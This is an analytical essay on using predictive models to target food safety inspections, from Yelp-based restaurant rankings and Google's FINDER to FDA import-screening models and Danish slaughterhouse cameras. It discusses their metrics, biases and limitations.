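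The comparison assumes that inspectors hold Asian and other restaurants to the same standard. If inspectors were more lenient with Asian restaurants, equal scores would hide a real difference in hygiene. If they were harsher, customers' bias would be worse than it looks.

A model that learned from complaints would send inspectors to Asian restaurants more often than their hygiene warranted. Chicago left complaint visits out of its training data for a similar reason. Reviews could also have the opposite effect by leaving out whole neighborhoods. Altenburger and Ho found that Yelp reviews in the county around Seattle cluster in the city and are sparse where more Asian residents live. They add that a competitor could trigger an inspection by posting the right words. These arguments are about what would happen if a city relied on reviews and don't come from a documented case.

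### Boston's contest

Boston gave working inspectors a review-based model. It found the model through a public contest that Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues helped to run and describe in *Crowdsourcing City Government* (2016). Contestants had twelve weeks with 34,879 past inspections and the matching Yelp data. More than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final entries. Yelp paid the prizes, $3,000 for the winner and $1,000 each for second and third place. Altenburger and Ho see a potential conflict of interest in that sponsorship, since Yelp stood to gain if its data proved useful.

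The organizers tested the entries on 364 inspections that took place after the deadline. This was a much better test than Seattle's because contestants could not have tuned their models to the results and the sample wasn't limited to extreme cases.

The target was also better than a yes-or-no label. It counted 1 point for a minor violation, such as a building defect, 2 for a major one, such as fruit flies, and 5 for a severe one, such as inadequate refrigeration. Still, five building defects counted as much as one case of inadequate refrigeration. During the test, inspectors recorded 1,593 minor, 153 major and 341 severe violations, for a total of 3,604 points, so minor violations made up 44% of the points the contestants were trying to predict.

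The scoring rule added to the mismatch with the city's goal. For each restaurant, it took the gap between log(predicted points + 1) and log(actual points + 1), then squared and averaged these gaps. The logarithms made the score depend on relative rather than absolute error. Predicting 2 points for a clean restaurant with 0 gives a gap of log 3, or about 1.10. Predicting 20 for a restaurant with 40 gives a gap of log(41/21), or about 0.67. The rule therefore penalized a small error about a clean restaurant more than a large error about a dirty one, although the city mainly wanted to find the dirty restaurants.

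Glaeser and colleagues recognized that the city would care about productivity instead, and estimated it separately. They calculated that if Boston had used the winning entry to choose its 364 visits, inspectors would have found 5,406 points, or 50% more. With the runner-up, inspectors would have found 32% more. These were projections, because inspectors had not visited all the restaurants the models would have chosen.

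### When inspectors overrode the rankings

In February and March 2016 the city tried the idea in practice. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, and *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives fuller results without naming the city.

Each inspector first ranked the restaurants in their own ward. The city added the top choices of two algorithms. One used each restaurant's average number of past violations. The other, the contest's runner-up, combined past violations with Yelp data and was easier for the city to run than the winning entry. The city shuffled all the choices into one list and asked the inspector to work down it. The city told inspectors that data had helped to pick some of the restaurants but did not mention algorithms.

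Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points of violations. Those that the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. The simple average did about as well as the Yelp model, which fits the Seattle re-analysis. However, the trial was too small to rule out a sizable difference between the two methods (the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +4 points).

But the inspectors mostly stuck to their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only the Yelp model had ranked there and 29% of those that only the simple average had.

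When the city asked why inspectors had overridden the rankings, the most common answer was distance. Yet inspectors often drove past the nearest restaurant chosen by the algorithms to reach their next stop. Glaeser and colleagues also checked whether the inspectors had favored overdue restaurants, more serious violations or busier places, and found no clear improvement on any of these. Habit may explain more, since the restaurants inspectors chose had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 for the Yelp model's choices and 3.2 for those of the simple average, and people involved in the trial said that inspectors considered older businesses riskier. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, concludes that inspectors overrode the rankings partly to serve other goals, but without better results overall.

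By the study's measure, the city found fewer violations because inspectors used their own judgment. But inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, and nobody knows how clean the rest were. If inspectors skipped restaurants the algorithms chose because they knew those restaurants were well run, the gain from following the lists would be smaller than the study estimated. A restaurant's past violations also depend partly on who inspected it, as in Chicago. This problem was probably milder in Boston because each list covered one ward, where many restaurants would have had the same inspectors in the past. Similarly, the fix that worked best in the Chicago simulations was to have each group of inspectors keep its own restaurants.

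Compared with the inspectors, the algorithms also chose more restaurants serving what Glaeser and colleagues call "ethnic cuisine" and fewer chains. Nobody had specified that they should do this or avoid it. Some health departments told the researchers they were wary of this kind of targeting. A city that wants to prevent it has to build a limit into the algorithm.

Other cities seem to have had a similar experience. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 inspection departments, and every one that had tried a sophisticated model had gone back to a simpler method. All 29 let inspectors make the final choice.

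### FINDER: symptom searches and places visited

Google's FINDER uses the searches people make when they feel ill, so it doesn't depend on customers deciding to write reviews. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that estimates whether a search is about food poisoning. It uses the words of the query, the results Google returned and the pages the person opened, which helps with vague or misspelled queries. For users who have agreed to share their location history, the system then looks up the restaurants they visited before the search. It calculates the percentage of each restaurant's visitors who later searched for symptoms, and restaurants with an unusually high percentage go on the list for inspection.

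Pooling data from many visitors helps correct for people's tendency to blame their last meal. If thirty people search for symptoms and all of them ate at the same café that week, the shared visit points to the café even if most of them had dinner somewhere else afterwards. In 38% of the cases that FINDER linked to a restaurant, the likely source was not the last restaurant the person had visited. That estimate is based on the strength of FINDER's own signals, not on laboratory tests of the patients.

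Health departments tried FINDER in Las Vegas from May to August 2016 and in Chicago from November 2016 to March 2017. Each morning they received a list of restaurants and sent inspectors, who did not know which visits FINDER had prompted. Of the 132 restaurants visited, 69 (52.3%) had a serious violation. On routine visits in the two cities over the same periods, inspectors found serious violations at 2,154 of 9,495 restaurants (22.7%).

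Kannan and colleagues point out that routine inspectors have to cover every restaurant. FINDER listed only the places with the strongest signals, using a cutoff that Sadilek and colleagues call arbitrary. A longer list would have included places with weaker signals, and the hit rate would probably have fallen. FINDER's higher hit rate therefore doesn't show that it is more than twice as good as routine inspection.

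Cities had also already classed more of FINDER's restaurants as high-risk, 63.6% compared with 52.9% of all the others that inspectors visited. The timing favored FINDER as well, because its inspections came soon after people seemed to have fallen ill, while routine visits fall on more or less arbitrary days. Good timing is a real advantage of the system, but the same restaurants might have looked better a month later. With only 132 visits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 61%.

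After adjusting for city and risk class, Sadilek and colleagues still found that restaurants flagged by FINDER had 3.16 times the odds of being unsafe compared with those inspected routinely (95% interval 2.22 to 4.51). Their abstract describes a similar odds ratio, 3.06 against all other inspections, as "3.1 times as likely" to be unsafe. That overstates the difference, because an odds ratio is well above the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common. The unadjusted rates were 52.3% and 24.7%, so the restaurants FINDER flagged were slightly more than twice as likely to be unsafe.

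Complaint inspections in Chicago are a fairer comparison, since they also target restaurants that somebody suspects. Inspectors found serious violations on 39.4% of complaint visits and 52.1% of the visits prompted by FINDER. Among high-risk restaurants, the rates were 39.4% and 47.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Altenburger and Ho criticize most such systems but praise Google for testing this one on new inspections instead of old data. However, they wrongly describe the comparison group as a random sample of restaurants.

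FINDER uses data much more closely related to illness than any of the other systems do, but the trial still judged its warnings by whether inspectors found violations. If a cook with norovirus infects forty customers on Monday and is at home when the inspector arrives on Thursday, the inspector may find a clean kitchen, and the trial would count FINDER's correct warning as a mistake. The trial could also count a mistaken warning as correct by coincidence, since more than a fifth of routine inspections find a serious violation. Matching stool samples from the people who fell ill to the food or staff would settle such cases, but the trial didn't include such samples.

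The system also relies on people falling ill quickly and then searching for their symptoms, so it can't detect arsenic or lead, which cause harm over years. It would also collect less data from neighborhoods where fewer people use Google or share their location. Ho and Altenburger warn that it could shift inspectors toward wealthier areas, a risk the trial did not measure. Sadilek and colleagues acknowledge that FINDER missed some restaurants that complaints had identified, partly because the cities could follow up only a small number of leads, and they recommend it as a supplement to existing inspections.

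### Britain's tool for businesses without a record

In both Seattle and Boston, a restaurant's past inspections were the most useful predictor, but a new business has none. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, local councils inspect food businesses and give each a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. Registrations rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the backlog of businesses awaiting a first inspection grew. The Food Standards Agency paid the technology company Cognizant to build a tool that would suggest which businesses to visit first.

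The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, the tool's public transparency record, describes a model built with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model used about 120 descriptors of each business and its surroundings, including its type, size and opening hours, the average rating in its council area, and local demographic and economic figures from the 2011 census. The tool predicted each business's rating from 0 to 5 and estimated the probability that the business would comply with hygiene rules. Council officers could see the results in a table or on a map.

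*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024), which is based on freedom of information requests, reports that the census figures covered residents' country of birth, passport and language, as well as house prices, life expectancy and disability. Another data source apparently labeled some businesses as Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

Very little of this concerns the kitchen. Two takeaways of the same type and size on the same street, with the same hours, would get almost the same prediction even if one had no hot water. The model could learn which kinds of business in which kinds of area tend to get low ratings, and some of that might help to sort a long list. But the census was already eleven years old when councils tried the tool, and a neighborhood can change a great deal in that time. The model also learned from businesses that officers had already inspected, which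 may differ from those that opened during the pandemic, some of them in private homes.

A predicted rating also leaves out how much harm a bad kitchen could do. Before the tool, councils considered whether a business served vulnerable people, how it handled food and how far its products traveled. Suppose a care home has a predicted rating of 4 and a small café a predicted rating of 3. Sorting by rating puts the café first, although an outbreak in the care home would be far more dangerous. The agency told councils never to use the prediction on its own and expected officers to consider these other factors themselves.

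### The risks on record and the decision to stop

The transparency record lists four risks, with a response to each:

- Some businesses are registered at home addresses, which may be personal information. The agency left these addresses out of the test version.
- The model could be biased, for example by consistently scoring one type of business lower. Developers used software to check for this.
- Officers who see a predicted rating could be influenced by it when they inspect. The response was a series of review sessions with experts and the agency's impact assessments.
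- Officers could trust the tool too much or too little. The agency wrote guidance on how to use it.

The response to the third risk looks weak. Review sessions don't stop an officer who expects a 1 from finding reasons to give one, and that rating could later become training data. In the FINDER trial, inspectors didn't know why they were visiting. A council could similarly have hidden the predicted rating from the visiting officer.

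The bias check also could not detect bias in officers' own ratings. According to the Food Standards Agency's June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses for food hygiene*, the software compared predictions with true values for different groups. Those true values were officers' ratings, so if officers had been harsher on some cuisines, an accurate model would reproduce that harshness and pass the check. There is no public evidence that they were. The case study names only economic bias, although the inputs included country of birth and type of cuisine.

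Fifteen councils tried the tool in a six-week pilot in 2022 that cost £100,000, according to *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*. The agency then decided not to use it, citing "multiple reasons and competing priorities" in its case study. The 2024 account quotes the agency's "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and type of food "could result in biases for certain types of businesses", and adds that many councils had found their own ways to deal with the backlog. The agency did not say that the predictions were inaccurate, and neither the transparency record nor the case study gives an accuracy figure. The February 2024 version of the record still describes the tool as being in testing, eight months after the case study announced that it would not be used.

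## The US Food and Drug Administration: choosing which shipments and factories to inspect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most American food apart from meat and poultry. It has to choose which of millions of shipments to inspect, and which of a large number of factories at home and abroad. It now uses AI for both choices.

Imports supply 94% of US seafood, 55% of fresh fruit and 32% of fresh vegetables, according to FDA's 2023 slides, *Needle in a Haystack*. Food imports came to about 15 million shipment lines that year, up 74% in a decade. A line is one product in an import declaration, so a container can hold several.

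FDA staff physically examine about 1% of food imports, according to Food Safety News (2016). Van Meer and colleagues report that on a typical day, a few inspectors at a port pick five to seven containers. Laboratory tests are even rarer. In fiscal year 2025, the agency reviewed nearly 75 million import lines of all kinds, including drugs and medical devices, and collected more than 25,000 samples (FDA, 2026). Even if every sample had come from an import, that would be about one for every 3,000 lines.

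### How PREDICT scores a shipment

FDA screens imports with a system called PREDICT, short for Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting. HHS's *Predictive Risk-Based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking*, from FDA's parent department, describes it as a rules engine that estimates the risk of each line. FDA's *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting (PREDICT)* (2014) and FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* set out the main steps:

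1. The importer's broker, known as an entry filer, submits the details of each line, including the product and the firms involved.
2. PREDICT applies its rules to those details and produces a risk score. The rules consider how risky the product is in general and the past record of the importer, manufacturer and shipper. For example, a rule might raise the score if FDA had refused the manufacturer's last shipment.
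3. If the risk is low and the data are complete, the filer can get a "may proceed" message without anyone at FDA looking at the line.
4. Otherwise, an FDA reviewer looks at the line and either releases it or orders an examination or a laboratory sample.

Many of the data come from FDA's own databases, and others from other federal agencies, states and foreign governments, according to *Imported Food Safety* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. LTD Management's summary of the findings (2016) reports that food with higher scores between 2012 and 2014 was more likely to be physically examined and more likely to be found to violate the rules.

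That is encouraging, but inspectors would find more violations in high-scoring food simply by examining more of it. A fair test compares the violation rates of the high-scoring and low-scoring lines they examined. The violations also included labeling faults, so finding a missing ingredient list could count as a success for the system, just as finding Salmonella could.

### Models trained on past samples

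Since 2019, the FDA has been adding machine learning models that find their own patterns in past results. They score supply chains, such as tuna from one firm, instead of single shipments. By late 2023, the agency had separate models for four hazards in imported food: harmful bacteria, toxic elements such as lead, decomposition in seafood, and unapproved antibiotics in seafood. It had also built models to predict which factory inspections would find serious violations.

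Van Meer and colleagues explain that, for the bacteria model, FDA combined more than ten years of import data with compliance records and background details, such as how long a firm had been in business. FDA used LightGBM, the same method as Britain's hygiene tool, and avoided deep learning because it wanted predictions it could explain. For each prediction, staff can see SHAP values, which estimate how much each variable raised or lowered the predicted risk.

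The model estimates each supply chain's probability of breaking the rules and flags those above a threshold. The threshold, which FDA staff can set by hand, varies with the hazard and the agency's capacity, so whether a supply chain counts as high-risk depends partly on the number of inspectors. The bacteria model flagged 12% of about 600,000 active supply chains. Port staff get the predictions as advice and still choose what to sample.

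The labels for most of these models are laboratory results, which are much closer to the hazard than a restaurant inspector's citations. The decomposition model instead predicts whether fish will fail an examiner's sensory test, which relies largely on smell. The hazard in decomposed fish is histamine and other toxic compounds that form during spoilage. Histamine can build up without making fish smell spoiled, so even perfect predictions of the test result would miss some dangerous fish.

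### The seafood pilot

The FDA first tried machine learning on imported seafood, testing the idea on existing data in 2019. From February to July 2021, it ran a model at all 328 US ports of entry, where the software returned a sampling recommendation within seconds. FDA (2022) called that phase successful but gave no hit rate. It also announced a third phase, which began on August 15, 2022.

The third phase had a better design than any of the restaurant trials. FDA planned to take 2,000 samples, half for bacteria and half for decomposition, and divide them equally among four groups of shipments: those flagged by both PREDICT and the new model, by PREDICT alone, by the new model alone, and by neither. Staff would use their expertise to help choose shipments for the last group, where violations would give some idea of what both systems miss. The officers collecting samples would not know which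 group a shipment belonged to. The agency expected to finish in late fiscal year 2023, but neither the 2023 slides nor a later version of FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* gives results by group.

The published evidence comes from a simpler comparison, in which FDA recorded each model's predictions, let staff choose samples as usual, and then checked the predictions against the results. The table shows the figures as of October 2023, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others, assuming the overall rate covers the same samples.

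| Model | Samples or inspections | Accuracy | Hit rate when flagged | Overall hit rate | Share of violations the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, imports | 3,726 | 73% | 5.5% | 3.4% | about 43% |
| Toxic elements, imports | 1,355 | 78% | 18.3% | 11.4% | about 27% |
| Decomposition, imported seafood | 2,133 | 73% | 11.3% | 4.6% | about 71% |
| Antibiotics, imported seafood | 977 | 91% | 11.1% | 4.4% | about 15% |
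| Serious violations, US facilities | 2,786 | 83% | 7.9% | 3.0% | about 44% |

To get the last column, let *a* be the accuracy, *b* the overall hit rate and *h* the hit rate when flagged. The share of samples the model flagged is then

*f* = (1 − *a* − *b*) / (1 − 2*h*)

and the share of violations it flagged is *f* × *h* / *b*. The bacteria model flagged about 27% of the samples, which contained about 43% of the violations.

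Flagged samples were in violation 1.6 to 2.6 times as often as samples in general, and FDA reports that all five differences are statistically significant. If staff took 1,000 samples from supply chains the bacteria model had flagged, they would find about 55 contaminated ones, compared with 34 in 1,000 samples in general. The later slides give a larger gain, "2-5x", but no sample counts.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for Seattle's reviews. The antibiotics model has the highest accuracy in the table, but it flagged only about 6 of the 43 samples with illegal residues. A model that classified every sample as clean would have been more accurate, at 95.6%.

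The low share of violations flagged matters because FDA also wants to use the models to decide which food not to sample. FDA lists "facilitating trade (not sampling those in compliance)" among the benefits. But supply chains the model doesn't flag aren't necessarily in compliance. In the bacteria test, they accounted for more than half of the contaminated samples.

The decomposition model's hit rate halved after its first test because decomposed fish were rarer in the later samples, not because the model had got worse. In the first test, on historical data, the hit rate was 22.4%. The published figures fit together only if about 10% of those test samples were violations, compared with 4.6% later. At the lower violation rate, a model with the same ability to tell good fish from bad would have a hit rate of about 11%, which matches the later result.

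FDA then began sharing predictions with port staff, and reports that results were as good or better. The later slides credit the models with 175 samples that broke the rules, but don't give the total number of samples taken because of the models' predictions, so readers can't calculate the hit rate. The slides also state that 13.6 million people "did not get harmed". FDA calculated this figure by dividing the 68 million kilograms of food these samples represented into half-kilogram servings and assuming that one serving in ten would have made someone ill.

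The 10% is an assumption, and it is strange to apply it equally to Salmonella, lead and antibiotic residues. The weight also looks doubtful, because FDA puts the food's declared value at $7.3 million, or about 11 cents a kilogram, which is very cheap for a mixture that includes seafood and spices. Van Meer and colleagues give different figures for late 2024: 184 samples, 47 million kilograms and 9.4 million people.

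FDA seems to have kept using the models after the pilot ended. In June 2026, Med Device Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities* listed reviewing import entries among the tasks FDA had begun to use AI for.

### What past samples leave out

All the figures in the table come from samples that someone chose to take, so selective labels are a problem here too. If port staff sampled one country's shrimp at random and another's only when the boxes had thawed, a model trained on the results would overestimate the second country's risk, and FDA's test would not reveal the error.

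FDA reports that 35% of the supply chains its models flag have never been sampled, so the models can direct staff to places they have overlooked. This is an advantage over simply returning to past offenders, because a model can flag a new exporter that resembles others that had problems.

The agency could follow up only some of these leads, though. The models together flag about 17% of active supply chains, or roughly 100,000, and 35% of that is about 36,000. FDA took fewer samples than that in fiscal 2025 across all the products it regulates. Supply chains that have never been sampled also have no results to compare with the predictions, so nobody can know how reliable the models are for them until staff have tested a good number.

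The choice of laboratory test also leaves gaps in the data. A shrimp sample tested only for antibiotics yields a label only for antibiotics. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, an industry group, told SeafoodSource that US authorities refused 81 shipments of shrimp over banned drugs in 2024 (*US Health Secretary Kennedy says government has increased inspections over radioactive shrimp*). A model trained on refusals like these can learn which kinds of exporter tend to use banned drugs, but nothing about other contaminants.

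### Radioactive shrimp

In the summer of 2025, US Customs and Border Protection found cesium-137, a radioactive product of nuclear reactions, in containers of frozen shrimp from the Indonesian company PT Bahari Makmur Sejati. Customs initially reported it at four ports, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. Food Safety News' *Indonesian officials say radioactive containers for shrimp were result of accident* (2025) later named seven.

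Customs detected the radiation in the shrimp with equipment that the government uses at ports to stop nuclear terrorism. FDA tested the shrimp only after customs raised the alarm, and confirmed cesium-137 in one breaded sample. In the summary of its notice, FDA credits its "ongoing screening efforts" with finding contaminated cloves from a second Indonesian company, but further down it explains that customs had again detected the radiation first.

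*Radioactive contamination suspected in recalled frozen shrimp* (Powers Health, 2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency said preliminary information pointed to a metal melting facility on the same industrial site as the shrimp company, or to scrap metal from it, as the likely source of the contamination. The company had shipped about 12 million pounds of shrimp to four US ports in July and August, and it recalled more than 300 containers.

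FDA said no product that had tested positive or set off a detector reached American shops. The recalls covered other shipments from the same company, and tests had not confirmed contamination in any of them. FDA's *2025 Recalls of Frozen Shrimp Products Associated with Cesium-137 Contamination* (2025) lists a recall as late as December 19.

FDA's food screening did include a program for cesium. In *Toxic Elements in Food and Foodware, and Radionuclides in Food* (2023), FDA instructs staff to sample imports from countries where contamination is most likely and to test every such sample for cesium-137. But there is no fixed schedule for imports, and the document's 20 example countries do not include Indonesia. The list, which still includes Yugoslavia, starts with Japan, Ukraine and Belarus, and most of the rest are in Europe, so it seems to reflect the nuclear accidents at Fukushima and Chernobyl.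 FDA corrected the document on September 19, 2025, a month after announcing the shrimp contamination, but still did not add Indonesia.

The instructions are also inconsistent about seafood. The cover page excludes seafood from the program's product codes, but the section on radioactive substances lists fish and seafood among the foods to emphasize. An officer could have chosen to sample Indonesian shrimp for cesium, but the written guidance gave little reason to do so.

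The machine learning models would not have helped, because none of the four import models covered radiation. A high score for antibiotics might have led someone to sample the shrimp, but the laboratory would have tested for antibiotics rather than radiation. PREDICT also uses the histories of firms and the general risk of products, but neither would have revealed that a nearby plant had melted radioactive scrap.

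A fifth model, for radiation, would not have solved this either. Training it would have required past cases of radioactive food, which would have directed it toward shipments from Japan and Eastern Europe. It would also have classed the shrimp and cloves as compliant if it had defined a violation as FDA's toxic elements model does, by whether a concentration exceeds a safe threshold. The shrimp contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second) and the cloves 732, both below the 1,200 at which FDA's guidance calls for action.

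FDA acted anyway, on the legal ground that the food appeared to have come from insanitary conditions. It said the shrimp posed no acute danger but that long-term exposure at such levels could be a health concern. The low reading from one sample did not rule out higher levels in the rest of the containers.

This case shows a gap in what food screening checked for. FDA has not published the scores for those shipments, so the case isn't evidence that an algorithm steered inspectors away from the shrimp. It is also hard to blame any targeting system for failing to predict a scrap-metal accident. The port detectors worked because they measure radiation directly and don't rely on past cases of radioactive shrimp. Most food hazards have no equivalent detector, so random samples and broader laboratory tests matter.

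FDA has since increased testing of Indonesian food for cesium. From October 31, 2025, it also required certificates for shrimp and spices from Java and the Lampung province of Sumatra, the first time it had used this power from Congress. Those measures suit the known problem, but they will also produce many cesium results from Indonesia and few from elsewhere, so a future model could learn to associate radioactive contamination only with Indonesian food.

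### One-day visits to low-risk factories

FDA also has to decide which factories to inspect. The law requires it to classify domestic food facilities as high-risk or not, using factors such as the known risks of the food and the firm's compliance history, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*. On May 6, 2026, the agency announced a pilot in which inspectors carry out "one-day inspectional assessments" at facilities judged low-risk, instead of inspections that might take several days.

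The pilot began in April and covers food, drugs, medical devices and clinical research. FDA (2026) says it chooses sites by product type, past inspection results and the nature of their operations. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said at a conference that AI identifies the low-risk sites. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, point out that FDA has not revealed which AI tools it uses, what data they draw on or where it sets the threshold. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA’s New Oversight Tool* (2026), written for its clients, suggests that FDA's internal AI system, Elsa, may guide the selection.

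By late April inspectors had made about 46 visits, and most ended with "No Action Indicated", meaning the inspector did not issue a formal list of objectionable conditions. The FDA did not say exactly how many, or how many of the sites made food.

Such a result is likely whether or not the AI chose well, because serious violations are uncommon. In FDA's test of its model for domestic food facilities, inspectors found one in only 3.0% of inspections. At that rate, full inspections of 46 randomly chosen sites would find one or two on average, with about a one in four chance of finding none.

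A model might improve on this only slightly. In the same test, the sites the model did not flag still had serious violations about 2.0% of the time, based on the table. Full inspections of 46 such sites would find 0.9 serious violations on average, compared with 1.4 at 46 random sites. If a one-day visit catches half of what a full inspection does, the averages fall to about 0.5 and 0.7. Nobody could tell a good model from a useless one with so few visits. These numbers are only illustrative, because FDA has not said that the pilot uses this model and the pilot extends well beyond food.

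"No Action Indicated" is a stricter standard than having no serious violations, because a site can fail it for a lesser problem on the inspector's list. To interpret the result, FDA would need to compare it with the outcome of full inspections at similar sites, and it has published no such comparison.

Shortening the visit makes a clean result even more likely, because inspectors have less time to find problems. FDA has not published a protocol for the one-day visit. Richardson and Snow expect inspectors to check that the site does what its registration states, follow up on old problems, walk through the facility and read a few records. In a food factory, those steps could reveal pests or a missing temperature log, but would be less likely to reveal Listeria in a drain.

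The agency responds that inspectors can extend a visit, and did so at some sites after making significant observations. It adds that one-day assessments supplement full inspections rather than replace them, and that higher-risk and more complex facilities are not eligible. These safeguards are useful, particularly the eligibility rule, which limits the harm if the AI misjudges a site. But inspectors have a reason to stay only if something looks wrong on the first day, so the option to extend does little to catch a hazard that takes longer to find.

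Makary argued that shorter visits let FDA reach more facilities, which "increases the net level of safety". That could be true. If a full inspection takes four days and a one-day visit finds more than a quarter as many problems, four short visits will find more problems than one full inspection, if the sites are comparable. But FDA makes the short visits where it expects the fewest problems. The argument is strongest if many of these facilities would otherwise get no visit at all.

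Firms may also adapt to inspections. King & Spalding advises clients that "First Impressions Matter" and suggests they attend to cleanliness, disrepair, pests, clutter, staff training and quality records. Much of this is good practice anyway, but the less time an inspector has, the more a tidy building counts, so Goodhart's law is a concern here too. Keeping the scoring method secret makes it harder for firms to game, but also stops outsiders from checking it.

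The FDA plans to use inspection results to improve its risk models, which could create a feedback loop. A site that passes a short inspection adds a clean result to its record, which could lower its risk score and qualify it for another short inspection. If the model gives a clean one-day inspection the same weight as a clean week-long one, it will gradually assign lower risk scores to the sites that inspectors have examined least.

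FDA plans to judge the success of the short visits by their length, how often inspectors extend them, and how useful the findings are for decisions about risk. None of these measures would show what the visits missed. A low rate of extensions could mean that the sites are safe or that a day is too short to see the problems. Full inspections of a random sample of the same sites would help distinguish between these explanations.

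*A Machine Learning Approach for Balancing Risk and Time*, by Rajane, Bindewald and colleagues, describes another FDA project, a model for deciding which import filers to check for accurate paperwork. The model was trained on data from 2,268 filers and has an AUC of 0.81, meaning that 81% of the time it ranks a filer who will fail above one who will pass. The priority score combines the predicted risk with the time since the last check. In the paper's example, a broker with a 69% predicted risk and no check for five years comes ahead of one with an 81% risk and a check two years ago. Even a filer wrongly rated as low-risk will therefore reach the top of the list eventually, though the check itself is no more thorough.

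The pilot was due to end on September 30, 2026. Makary resigned soon after announcing it, and in June Foley's *FDA’s One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) reported no sign that his departure would change the plan. FDA does not appear to have published any results since the end date or said whether the short visits will continue.

### Fewer inspections to learn from

FDA introduced the pilot after a sharp fall in its inspections abroad. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, analyzed federal data and found that inspections of foreign food facilities were at their lowest since 2011, apart from the pandemic. About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed staffing cuts. Richardson and Snow add that the agency kept its inspectors' positions but lost many support staff, including people who arranged foreign travel. Short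 visits could help by letting an inspector see several factories on one trip.

Better targeting can make up for some lost inspections, but it depends on inspection data. With fewer visits, the models have less new evidence about foreign factories and must rely more on old results and firms' own reports. Waldman and Roberts mention that FDA investigators have found fake test data indicating that food was free of pathogens. A model that treated such records as accurate would rate those factories as safer than they are, and discovering the fraud requires an on-site inspector.

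In April 2025, CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* reported that the agency was drawing up plans to leave most routine domestic food inspections to state and local authorities. An FDA spokesperson said it was false that the agency was suspending routine inspections. The officials CBS cited said the plans were not final and might need money from Congress. FDA already pays 43 states and Puerto Rico to do some of this work, and one current and one former official said the shift could free its own staff for foreign and higher-priority inspections.

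Such a shift would not necessarily make food less safe, since state inspectors may know local plants better, but it would make inspection records harder to compare. Even within a single department, Chicago's inspectors differed widely in how often they cited violations. If dozens of state agencies differ even a fraction as much, a national model trained on their records could underestimate the risk in lenient states, and FDA could send its remaining inspectors elsewhere.

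## Slaughterhouse cameras: visible defects and invisible bacteria

FDA's models pick out a few shipments from millions. In a slaughterhouse, an inspector has traditionally looked at every carcass, so every animal gets a record and selective labels are less of a problem. But inspectors can record only what they see, feel or cut open in a few seconds. Camera systems are now learning to produce the same records, and they have trouble detecting the same hazards that inspectors do.

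### How a camera inspects a pig

Inspectors look for disease and dirt. *Preliminary investigation into the development or acquisition of advanced digital post-mortem inspection* (Duffy, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2024), a review for Ireland's agriculture department, lists the usual findings. In chickens these include abscesses, inflamed livers, fluid in the belly and emaciation; in pigs, pneumonia, tail bites and pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lungs and chest). In every species, inspectors also look for feces on the meat. They have little time, since large Irish poultry plants process about 12,000 birds an hour, or more than three a second.

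One of the best-documented camera systems inspects pig carcasses at a slaughterhouse in Horsens, Denmark. *Vision til kødkontrol* (2024), the final report from Teknologisk Institut, the Danish institute that built the system, describes 18 cameras in four towers beside the line. The system identifies each carcass by an electronic tag, and the towers photograph it one after another. A neural network then finds the carcass's outline, so that the system doesn't attribute dirt on one carcass to another.

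A second network estimates the probability that each pixel shows feces. The software groups pixels above a threshold into spots and ignores spots that are too small. It applies stricter settings around the pelvic opening, where removing the gut often leaves feces behind. Carcasses with any remaining spots go to a trimming station, where a screen shows staff what the system found.

The networks' training labels for feces came mostly from the institute's own staff, who marked the dirty areas on several thousand photographs. For pleurisy, the institute used the codes that inspectors had entered for each carcass. These codes provided far more examples but included the inspectors' mistakes.

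The developers deliberately made the software ignore tattoos, ear holes and areas with visible teeth, since dirty teeth look like certain kinds of feces. This prevents many false alarms, but the system also misses real feces in those places. It can't detect feces behind flaps of skin either, and its detections are less certain away from the pelvic opening because it had fewer examples from the rest of the body.

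### What the Danish trial found

*Beyond human vision* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2026) compared the camera with official inspectors on 69,215 pig carcasses over 16 working days in 2024. The camera detected 31.6% of contaminated carcasses (its sensitivity, 95% interval 27.6% to 39.1%), while the inspectors detected 22.0% (17.6% to 28.9%). The inspectors correctly passed 99.3% of clean carcasses (their specificity), compared with 97.9% for the camera.

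Suppose 100 of 1,000 carcasses have feces on them. At these rates, the camera would find about 32 of the 100 and wrongly flag 19 clean carcasses, while the inspectors would find 22 and wrongly flag six. If the two erred independently, using both would find about 47. This is a good argument for adding the camera, since a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary trimming. But more than half of the contaminated carcasses would still pass, which shows how weak the existing inspection is.

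Nobody knew which carcasses were really contaminated, so these figures come from a statistical method called latent class modeling. It treats the true state of each carcass as unknown and works backward from how often the camera and the inspectors agree. If a share *π* of carcasses is contaminated, the share that both of them flag should be

*π* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂)

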